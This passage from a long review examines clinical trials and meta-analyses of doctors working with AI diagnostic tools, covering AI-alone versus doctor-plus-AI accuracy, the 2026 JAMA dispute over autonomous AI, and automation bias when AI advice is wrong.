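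However, the journal publishes these cases because they are baffling, unlike most cases doctors see. McDuff and colleagues call them "diagnostic puzzles" and warn that doing well on them is weak evidence of a doctor's wider competence. A tool that helps with occasional strange cases might be a nuisance in routine ones.

### From puzzles to patient records

In both Goh's trial and McDuff's, someone else had already questioned the patient, chosen the tests and written up the findings. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, had the AI do more of this itself. Their system, MIRA, is an AI agent, an LLM that can take actions through other software. It worked in a simulated electronic record built from real emergency cases. A second LLM played the patient, answering questions using only the history in the record. MIRA decided what to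 ask, requested an examination, ordered blood tests and scans, read the results and made a diagnosis.

MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly. Using the same simulation for the same cases, four board-certified doctors were right in 78.1%, and a mixed group of four residents and two board-certified doctors was right in 71.1%. News reports usually give only the 78.1% figure.

Every patient in the comparison had one of eight diseases, among them appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatitis. So the study can't show how MIRA would perform on patients with a rare disease, or with stomach pain and nothing seriously wrong. The simulated patients' histories came from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis, so the histories probably include the relevant symptoms and describe them clearly. Ferber and colleagues add that the model's training data might have included the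 database, although they think this unlikely.

Some of MIRA's lead may also come from gathering more information rather than reasoning better. It requested 51% of the blood tests that the hospital had originally done, compared with 28% for the board-certified doctors. The widest gap (95.2% against 78.6%) was in pancreatitis, which doctors often confirm with a blood test. Thoroughness is an advantage, but doctors ordering tests in an unfamiliar simulation may stop earlier than they would at work.

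Nobody paired MIRA with a doctor, so the result concerns AI alone. The same is true of an experiment on 76 real patients at a Boston hospital, which Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Araştırma*, they gave OpenAI's o1 model and emergency doctors the electronic records available when patients arrived, including vital signs and nurses' notes. The model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients, compared with 50% to 55.3% for the doctors. The sample was small, and the model's lead over the more accurate doctors was nine patients (51 versus 42). This is still the most realistic of these comparisons, because nobody had rewritten the records as a neat narrative. But the model was given only text, while a doctor at the bedside can also see that someone is gray and sweating.

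There is little evidence from live care. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of an AI that made recommendations in virtual urgent care, mainly for respiratory and urinary complaints. Even though the researchers selected simple problems and complete records, the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases. The doctors who judged the recommendations were not blinded. Abstaining might be a good feature in a tool that generates diagnoses, since a wrong answer can mislead, but it means that accuracy was measured only on the 79% of cases where the AI was confident enough to make a recommendation.

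None of the eight studies tabulated in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports whether patients got better. That seems typical of the field. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult did measure patient outcomes, but AI Consult flags possible omissions rather than generating diagnoses.

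### What the meta-analyses add

Individual trials differ so much in cases and scoring that it helps to look for patterns across many of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues analyzed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI in a 2025 paper whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. They concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinician-AI teams rarely do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that, in an analysis of 52 studies, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, and fewer than half of the teams beat both members. These figures are best treated as approximate, because the abstract gives neither of them and "rarely" suggests a good deal less than half.

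The two findings are compatible, because clinicians working with the AI can be more accurate than clinicians alone and still less accurate than the AI alone. If a clinic must have a clinician make the decision, the gain over clinicians alone is what matters. The shortfall against the AI matters only if the clinic could let the AI decide alone.

According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a broader meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that working with AI improved results when people were more accurate than the model and worsened them when the model was more accurate. But *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analyzed the 74 papers behind that meta-analysis, attributes the poor average result to experiments designed with too little attention to how people learn. This is a fair criticism of the medical trials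 too, because a doctor who uses an unfamiliar tool for an hour has little chance to learn where it tends to go wrong.

### Why the AI can score higher alone

In McDuff's trial, clinicians who used AMIE scored 52%, but a clinician who copied its list would have scored 59%. Clinicians can score lower than the AI because they don't get the right answer out of it or don't recognize that answer when they see it.

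Poor prompting could explain the first kind of loss. In Goh's trial, researchers refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone over several attempts. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and 29 of the 50 had used such a chatbot less than once a month or not at all. Those who used chatbots more often seemed to gain more from GPT-4, about 5 points, but the interval runs from −7 to 16. *From Tool to Teammate* addressed this with a version of GPT-4 that had the instructions already written. Clinicians who used it did better than those with conventional resources, as Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium*.

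Prompting can't be the only explanation, though. In the management trial, doctors used the same chatbot at about the same time and scored within a point of GPT-4 alone. This is likely because GPT-4 was not very good at that task, so they had little advantage to lose. Newer models may change this. On five management cases, the o1 model scored 89%, while doctors with conventional resources scored 34%. A new trial would be needed to measure how much of that lead doctors would keep if they used o1.

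Clinicians can also see correct advice and reject it. Goh and colleagues' trial did not measure how often this happened, so *Augmentation or erosion?* treats dismissed suggestions and anchoring on the doctor's first list as hypotheses. These are plausible, given how often Penda's clinicians only partly followed good red alerts. The JAMA article that epocrates summarizes cites evidence that people are reluctant to take an algorithm's advice in 75% of studies on the subject, and that experts are the most reluctant.

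As the AI becomes more accurate, clinicians who reject even a few of its correct diagnoses have to fix a larger share of its mistakes to match its accuracy. Suppose the AI is right in 60 of 100 cases, and clinicians reject a tenth of its correct diagnoses and then get half of those cases wrong. They lose 3 correct diagnoses, so they match the AI if they fix 3 of its 40 mistakes, or about one in 13. If the AI is right in 90 cases and clinicians reject and misdiagnose at the same rates, they lose 4.5 correct diagnoses and have to fix 4.5 of its 10 mistakes, or almost half.

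Clinicians with AI also score lower than AI alone partly because of how researchers design the studies. "GPT-4 alone" had a doctor's summary of the patient and a researcher's prompt. In a clinic, someone has to ask a patient whether her pain comes on when she climbs stairs, and decide that the answer belongs in the notes. Goh and colleagues say that their results don't justify using LLMs for diagnosis without a doctor, largely for this reason. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a *BMJ Digital Health & AI* article, compares such studies to licensing exams, which isolate complex reasoning from the rest of the job.

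The rubric probably helped GPT-4 as well. A language model fills in every box in every case, including the findings against its third-choice diagnosis. A doctor with an hour for six cases may know that a finding argues against gallstones and not bother to write it down. The 16-point gap amounts to three or four rubric points per case, and some of these could reflect unwritten reasoning instead of missed diagnoses. Scoring does not explain all of the AI's advantage, though, because AMIE alone also beat clinicians on top-1 and top-10 accuracy, which are less affected by this problem.

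Vignettes have also become too easy to distinguish between good models. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that GPT-5 gave the correct final diagnosis in 96.7% of the English vignettes and 89.7% of the Polish versions. Other tests still reveal weaknesses. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a benchmark of 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. Across 31 LLMs, recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's scores on medical knowledge tests predicted its safety only moderately well.

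### The dispute in JAMA

In August 2026, JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. It argues that AI alone is likely to outperform both doctors and doctors who use AI at five tasks: taking a history, making a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. In a passage quoted by Medical Economics, Emanuel and his coauthors write that having humans correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance." They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030.

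The article's evidence includes Goh's 92% against 76% and the meta-analysis of 106 experiments. epocrates lists several other comparisons from it. In one, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset. In another, AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated consultations, compared with 37% for primary care doctors. The article makes an exception for radiology, on the view that AI and doctors work best together there because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

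Some of these comparisons favor the AI. The 15.9% matches the top-1 score of McDuff's clinicians before they could look anything up. With a search engine, which any doctor has, they scored 24.3%. The doctors in AMIE's simulated consultations had to talk to actors by text chat, which they were not used to. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which treats patients online with AI, and one of the authors has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

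John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that many of the studies are simulations, some were not blinded, and some don't support the thesis. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he also cited a February 2026 *Nature* study, which found that most patients cannot communicate well enough with LLMs to benefit from the models' medical information. That is a serious problem for AI working alone, because patients would have to describe their own cases, whereas doctors wrote the descriptions in the vignettes. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT is less than four years old and the forecast concerns the next four.

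Whyte also argues, in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that nobody would want an LLM to treat them for chest pain in an emergency room. He may be right about what patients want, but that is not evidence about accuracy, and the AMA has an interest in keeping doctors in charge. Few doctors use AI for diagnosis so far. In a March AMA survey cited in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, only 17% of doctors who use AI said they used it to help with diagnosis.

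The JAMA article's claim that AI alone often scores higher than doctors on written cases is well supported. Its claim that doctors make the AI worse is less so. That claim fits Goh's diagnosis trial and McDuff's lists, but in the management trial doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as the model. Two other studies suggest that doctors can make the AI's diagnoses more accurate. One, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covered more than 2,100 cases and 40,000 diagnoses, according to ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses*. Groups that combined several doctors with several models were the most accurate, because people and models tend to make different mistakes, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Those were also written cases, and few clinics can convene several doctors for one patient.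 The other study, by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found that input from doctors improved the diagnoses that AI models gave in complex cases, as reported in *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*. Giving a doctor a chat window is only one way to combine their judgement with the AI's, and whether doctors add anything seems to depend on how the two are combined.

Both sides can also dismiss unwelcome studies as out of date. *Evaluating generative AI in medical diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 83 studies, found that generative AI matched non-expert doctors but fell short of experts. The JAMA paper set it aside because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable, but it also applies to Goh's trial, which used GPT-4. If newer models are better, AI alone should score higher now than it did in that trial, but a trial from 2023 can't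 show whether doctors have become better at using AI.

Robert Wachter, a doctor whose book the JAMA article criticizes, agrees with the article that people sometimes make the AI's result worse. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he also expects AI to learn to summarize messy real cases accurately. But he disagrees about how much of medicine this covers, because doctors do much more than diagnose and choose treatments, and he thinks patients will keep valuing that other work.

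A trial could compare the accuracy of AI alone with that of a doctor using the same AI by randomly assigning real patients to one or the other. An ethics committee would probably require a doctor to monitor the AI-only group and intervene when something looked dangerous. After an intervention, that patient would no longer be receiving care from AI alone, which would blur the difference between the two groups.

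## What do clinicians do when the generated diagnosis is wrong?

Most trials include too few wrong AI diagnoses to show much about how often doctors reject them. Some researchers therefore run experiments that focus on wrong diagnoses, which they often write themselves.

In the usual study design, clinicians work through cases with AI advice that is right for some and wrong for others, without being told which. Researchers then compare accuracy on the cases with wrong advice to accuracy without advice. The unaided answers can come from the same clinicians in an earlier round or from a separate group.

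### Agreement is not the same as harm

The unaided answers are needed because a clinician can agree with a wrong diagnosis without being misled by it. Suppose an AI wrongly diagnoses gastritis in the woman who is having a heart attack, and seven of the ten doctors who see its answer also choose gastritis. If four of the seven would have chosen gastritis anyway, the AI misled three of the six doctors who would otherwise have been right, even though 70% agreed with it.

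In a trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI that analyzes microscope slides of lung tissue, eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without the AI, in two rounds four weeks apart (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*). Accuracy was 91.7% with the AI and 83.2% without it.

The AI's answer was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 pairs of readings. Pathologists who saw the wrong answer gave the same one in 93 of those 120 (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 the pathologist had been right without it, so the 77.5% rate may overstate how much pathologists over-relied on the AI.

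Those 12 readings are 0.2% of all the pairs and 10% of the 120 pairs in which the AI was wrong. At most 39 of the unaided readings in those 120 pairs can have been right, so the pathologists lost at least 31% of their right answers there to wrong advice.

Even these 12 errors may not all be due to the AI, because people who read the same slide twice, weeks apart, sometimes reach different diagnoses. In another 20 pairs, the pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it, but had not adopted a wrong AI answer.

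Under-reliance on the AI was a larger problem than over-reliance in this trial. Pathologists using the AI were wrong in 8.3% of readings, although the AI was wrong in only 2.3%. In more than three-quarters of these errors, the AI had shown them the right answer.

### When researchers plant the errors

PulmoFoundation made too few mistakes to show much about how people handle them. Researchers can get more data by planting errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did in a 2023 mammography experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

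The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The researchers simulated the suggestions and presented them as coming from a newly developed AI product, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, after a run of good advice. Because the comparison is between wrong and right advice, the 60-point difference includes the loss of useful help as well as the harm from being misled.

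Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from an LLM's errors, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 licensed doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what LLMs can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's real recommendations, and the other half could consult versions into which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. Nobody had to use the AI, and all the doctors also had conventional resources. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

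| | Correct advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the cases with errors. Some doctors never opened the advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

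However, the trial can't show whether flawed AI advice is worse than none, because the comparison group had correct AI advice. Doctors whose AI advice is wrong half the time might still do better than doctors without AI. In a sister trial, according to LUMS, the Pakistani university where Qazi works, 58 doctors with 20 hours of AI training scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources, though scores in the two trials aren't directly comparable.

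The trial also can't show how much the course helped, because all 44 doctors had taken it. Trained doctors can still be misled, but untrained doctors might have done worse. LUMS describes training in evaluating AI output as essential for safe adoption. This is a reasonable precaution, but neither trial tests it, since every doctor in the sister trial was trained too. A 20-hour course may well be worthwhile, but hospitals shouldn't rely on it alone.

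### When the AI makes its own mistakes

Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than an AI's real ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by using a working AI that was very accurate on about half of their images and often far off on the rest. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each image were tumor cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if a sample contains too little tumor.

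The experts made estimates for 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, for the same 20 with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing.

In 38 of the 560 assessments with the AI (7%), the AI's estimate was on the wrong side of that line, and so was the estimate of an expert who had been right without it. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. By this measure, the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI, off by about 12 percentage points instead of 14. Both can be true because most improvements don't move an estimate across the line. For example, an expert who moves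 from 60% to 50% when the truth is 45% has improved, but was already on the correct side.

Experts did not have to accept the AI's answer for it to mislead them. Rosbach and colleagues measured how much weight they gave it:

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − I| + |F − A|)

Here I is the expert's independent estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the expert's final estimate. Reliance ranges from 0, when the expert ignores the AI, to 1, when the expert adopts its answer. Suppose an image is 18% tumor, the expert first estimates 20% and the AI estimates 40%. If the expert compromises on 30%, reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5, and the expert has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The actual average reliance was 0.51. Experts gave less weight to the AI's worse estimates but did not disregard them. Most diagnosis differs from this task because a doctor can't choose a midpoint between two conditions,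 such as gastritis and a heart attack.

Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent. Experts went from right to wrong in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. Their final estimates in those assessments were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Average reliance also rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, which would pull the experts further toward a wrong estimate. But the comparison of error sizes rests on only 19 assessments in each condition, and a ten-second timer is not much like the pressure of a long list of cases.

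The 7% is within the range of 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from the review by Goddard and colleagues. It probably includes some ordinary inconsistency between attempts. Experts working alone are off by an average of 14 points, so an estimate near 25% can easily fall on the other side of the cutoff the second time. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

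In August 2026, a German-led team, Chanda, Wies and colleagues, published a similar experiment with an LLM in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before answering and cites the passages it used. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly about diagnosis or treatment. After each answer, the doctors saw CORA's choice and its citations, judged whether the citations supported that choice, and could change their own answer.

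Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, a ratio of almost five to one. That ratio looks reassuring partly because the doctors seldom had a right answer to lose to bad advice. Chanda and colleagues therefore counted only the cases where reliance could change the result:

- In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong and CORA was right. The doctor switched to CORA's answer in 110 of them (64%).
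- In 48 decisions the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. The doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%).

The other six changes from right to wrong must have happened when CORA agreed with the doctor's right answer, so they look more like slips than over-reliance. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the doctors used some judgement, since people who deferred blindly would have abandoned nearly all of their 48 right answers. But abandoning about a third of them is still serious if the missed diagnosis is melanoma.

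The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may come from thinking again. The doctors were also answering exam questions that always included the right answer among the options, whereas a patient's diagnosis may not be on any list.

### Do explanations help?

An obvious remedy is for the AI to give its reasons so that clinicians can spot the bad ones. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 JAMA study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to Michigan Engineering, the clinicians saw the chest X-rays and case details of patients with respiratory failure. An AI rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. Half the clinicians also received an explanation of the AI's decision.

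Some of the AI models were systematically biased and repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Bokov and colleagues report that the biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. This makes sense because highlighting part of an X-ray only shows where the model found its evidence. The clinician still has to judge whether that part of the image supports pneumonia, and a clinician who can do that needs the AI less. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which highlighted images made radiologists defer faster to the AI's diagnoses, whether they were right or wrong.

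Explanations in words can be harmful too. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 medical students correct explanations, misleading ones or none. The students had not yet begun their main hospital training. Each group of 37 answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. According to EndoAI (2026), the explanations were similar in length and format, so students couldn't tell correct ones from misleading ones by appearance.

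Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. The trial had only 37 students per group, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the correct explanations. Its results also may not apply to practicing doctors, who have more knowledge to check an explanation against.

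A larger dermatology study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), ran two experiments with 153 primary care doctors and 623 people with no medical training. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Participants diagnosed pictures of skin lesions with different kinds of help. According to Digital Health Insights, these included an AI prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation written by an LLM, and example images of similar conditions.

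MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people trusted the AI's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while doctors did best with the prediction alone. The doctors' result suggests that an explanation can be unhelpful even when it doesn't mislead anyone. Reading it takes time and attention that the doctor could spend on the image.

Citations ought to be the most useful kind of explanation, because a doctor can check them. In the CORA study, doctors used them as a guide to whether the answer was right:

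| | Doctor judged that a citation supported CORA's answer | Doctor judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong and its citations seemed irrelevant, doctors who had the right answer almost always kept it. When the citations seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, doctors abandoned 15 of their 23 right answers. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without proving the answer, and the doctors did not reliably notice the difference.

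Trusting the citations was still sensible on average. Chanda and colleagues had three doctors rate the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the raters found support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But because most of its answers had apparent support, so did about 11 of its 24 wrong answers to these questions. A doctor who checks citations is least likely to catch those errors.

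These figures don't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. The doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more highly. The key comparison also includes only 48 decisions. An experiment could test this by attaching good, irrelevant or no citations to the same wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues cite one study of people without medical expertise in which even randomly chosen citations increased trust.

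An explanation helps people catch errors only if it looks worse when the answer is wrong. LLMs write equally fluent reasons for correct and incorrect answers, so Bokov and colleagues are right to recommend testing persuasiveness separately from correctness.

### Warning about the AI's answer

Qazi's group later tried a more direct approach, telling doctors when to be suspicious. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again planted serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of its answer for each case. The rating was a percentage with a red, yellow or green traffic light, and the researchers calculated it by averaging ratings from three LLMs from different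 families.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings were in effect a flagging tool that checked the AI's diagnosis instead of the doctor's. This use of flags is promising because doctors have more reason to recheck an answer marked as doubtful than an unmarked one.

The benefit may be smaller with real errors. The researchers planted the mistakes in one model's answers, so three other models had a good chance of detecting them. When an LLM makes its own mistake on a difficult case, other LLMs may make the same one and give the wrong answer a green light. The researchers also tested the two kinds of warning together, so we can't tell which one helped. If the benchmark figure produced most of the benefit, a clinic could provide it at almost no cost.

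### Novices and experts

Experience protects clinicians from wrong advice, but only partly. Dratsch and colleagues found falls in accuracy at every level:

| Radiologists | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Moderate experience did very little to protect radiologists from wrong AI advice. All three groups did about equally well when the advice was right, so auditing those cases would not show which radiologists could work safely when it was wrong.

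Other studies found effects in the same direction. *Stuck on Suggestions* divided its experts into four groups by years in the field, and reliance on the AI fell by about 0.06 from each group to the next, a small change from a typical level of about 0.5. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of breast imaging, reports a much larger effect of training, with an odds ratio of 0.09. The direction of that effect is more believable than its size, because the study compared only 20 residents at two levels of training, and they read descriptions of scans rather than the scans themselves.

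*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often. At least for wrong diagnoses, these findings count against the claim by Janhonen and colleagues that experts are no better protected than amateurs. An expert can often see that a diagnosis doesn't fit.

In the tumor-cell experiment, experts who felt surer of their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI. But experts relied on it more when they felt surer of their final, AI-assisted estimates, and having the AI raised their confidence overall. A clinician's certainty after reading the AI's answer may therefore come from the AI rather than from an independent check.

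Novices also gain more when the AI is right. In the PulmoFoundation trial, accuracy rose by 12.5 points among junior pathologists and 4.4 points among senior ones. This is a problem for clinics because the staff who benefit most from a generated diagnosis are also the least able to reject a wrong one.

Experts can still come out worse overall, because they have fewer errors to correct. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 patients, and both behave like the doctors in the CORA study. When they are wrong and the AI is right, they switch 64% of the time, and when they are right and the AI is wrong, they give up the right answer 35% of the time. In this invented example:

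- The junior doctor is wrong where the AI is right in 200 cases, and right where the AI is wrong in 50. Following the AI corrects 128 errors and causes about 18.
- The specialist is wrong where the AI is right in 30 cases, and right where the AI is wrong in 60. Following the AI corrects about 19 errors and causes 21.

The same habits help the junior doctor a great deal but leave the specialist slightly worse off. To benefit, the specialist would have to be more skeptical than the junior doctor or use a better AI.

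### Why the measured rates differ so much

Published figures for over-reliance run from well under 1% to more than three-quarters. Much of this spread comes from what researchers choose to count.

| Study | How often the AI was wrong | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% of readings | Wrong AI answers that pathologists matched | 77.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% of readings | All readings that were right without the AI and matched its wrong answer with it | 0.2% |
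| Rosbach and colleagues | Large errors on about half of the images | All assessments that went from right to wrong with a wrong AI estimate | 7% |
| Chanda and colleagues | About one answer in eight | Right answers that doctors gave up when the AI was wrong | 35% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | Fall in accuracy from right to wrong suggestions | 37 to 60 points |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Loss in score compared with doctors who had correct advice | 14 points |

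As a share of all decisions, harmful changes were ten times as common with CORA (17 of 736, or 2.3%) as with PulmoFoundation (0.2%), but CORA was also wrong more than five times as often. The rates are closer when only cases where the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong are counted, at 35% for CORA and at least 31% for PulmoFoundation. Each of these percentages is based on fewer than 50 decisions, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, the 0.2% rate in the PulmoFoundation trial is probably due more to the AI's accuracy, and to the pathologists' own difficulty with the cases it got wrong, than to unusual vigilance.

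The term "over-reliance" can describe different things. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) measured whether doctors trusted an AI's output, not whether they changed a diagnosis. It reports over-reliance of 27.4% for one model, based on 67 wrong outputs that doctors trusted. The counts imply that 27.4% is the share of trusted outputs that were wrong. If so, doctors trusted about two-thirds of the wrong outputs.

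Two trials with the same number of AI errors may still test clinicians very differently. An AI's own mistakes tend to occur in cases that clinicians also find hard, but researchers can plant mistakes in easy cases, where more clinicians would have been right without the AI and so could be misled by it. Researchers can also choose how obvious a planted mistake is.

Participants' expectations also differ between studies. Dratsch and colleagues first showed participants ten correct suggestions, which encouraged trust. In the CORA study, nobody told the doctors whether any answer had been right, so they could not learn where the system tended to fail. Doctors who use a tool for months might learn its weaknesses if they find out what happened to their patients. They might also become complacent after a long run of good answers.

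The effort of checking also differs, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to an AI when its answer is harder to verify. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again in seconds, whereas a doctor reading a written case can't ask the patient another question. In a clinic, the doctor treating the woman with upper abdominal pain can order an ECG and get an independent answer within minutes.

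Two widely reported experiments with 223 physicians, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in 2026, tested AI advice about treatment rather than diagnosis. According to another article from Digital Health Insights (2026), doctors trusted the AI's classification of patients over their own evidence, even in an experiment where the treatment had no effect. This supports the idea that AI advice can override what doctors observe, but it doesn't show how often they accept a wrong diagnosis.

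Researchers can't ethically plant wrong diagnoses in the care of real patients, so evidence from practice depends on errors that software makes by itself. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of patients whom ECG software wrongly labeled as having atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

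## What do direct comparisons of the two designs show?

No trial with real patients appears to have compared a tool that only flags omissions with one that only generates diagnoses. The closest experiments compared timing, by showing some clinicians a tool's suggestions before they had reached a diagnosis and others afterwards. Suggestions tended to help at either point. Early suggestions helped slightly more in two of the three experiments, but most of the advice in those two was good, which favors showing it early.

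Timing is an important difference between the designs, because a tool can't check for omissions until the clinician has written something down. It isn't the only difference, since a tool that generates diagnoses still gives the clinician a full list even if it shows that list late.

Some live trials evaluate generating tools, but they don't compare them with flagging tools. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the protocol for the DDx-BRO trial, describes emergency departments that use Isabel Pro, a commercial version of the Isabel program, in some periods and not in others. That comparison can show whether Isabel Pro improves on ordinary care, but not whether a flagging tool would do better.

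### The same AI before or after the doctor

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of timing with an LLM. Seventy American doctors, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with GPT-4. The cases and the 19-point rubric came from Goh's trial, but this time the researchers gave GPT-4 ready-made instructions for working with a doctor.

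In the first-opinion group, 27 doctors pasted each case into the program before answering. It returned five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps. The doctors then wrote their own answers and could ask for a table comparing their reasoning with the AI's.

In the second-opinion group, 43 doctors first answered each case using only conventional resources. They then pasted the case and their answers into GPT-4, which was instructed to analyze the case independently and then display a table of all the candidate diagnoses, with who had proposed each one and the points for and against it. The doctors could question the AI before keeping or revising their answers.

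Neither workflow exactly matches either design. The second-opinion group received a critique like one from a flagging tool, but also saw the AI's own diagnoses.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the second-opinion group's score on its own first answers, given before those doctors saw the AI's, rather than the score of a separate control group. Their improvement of about 7 points could therefore include some benefit from looking at the case again. Doctors who know that help is coming may also put less effort into a first answer, but that probably didn't matter much here, since unaided doctors in Goh's trial had a median score of 74% on the same cases. The first-opinion group has no unaided score, so its 10-point advantage comes from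 a comparison with different doctors.

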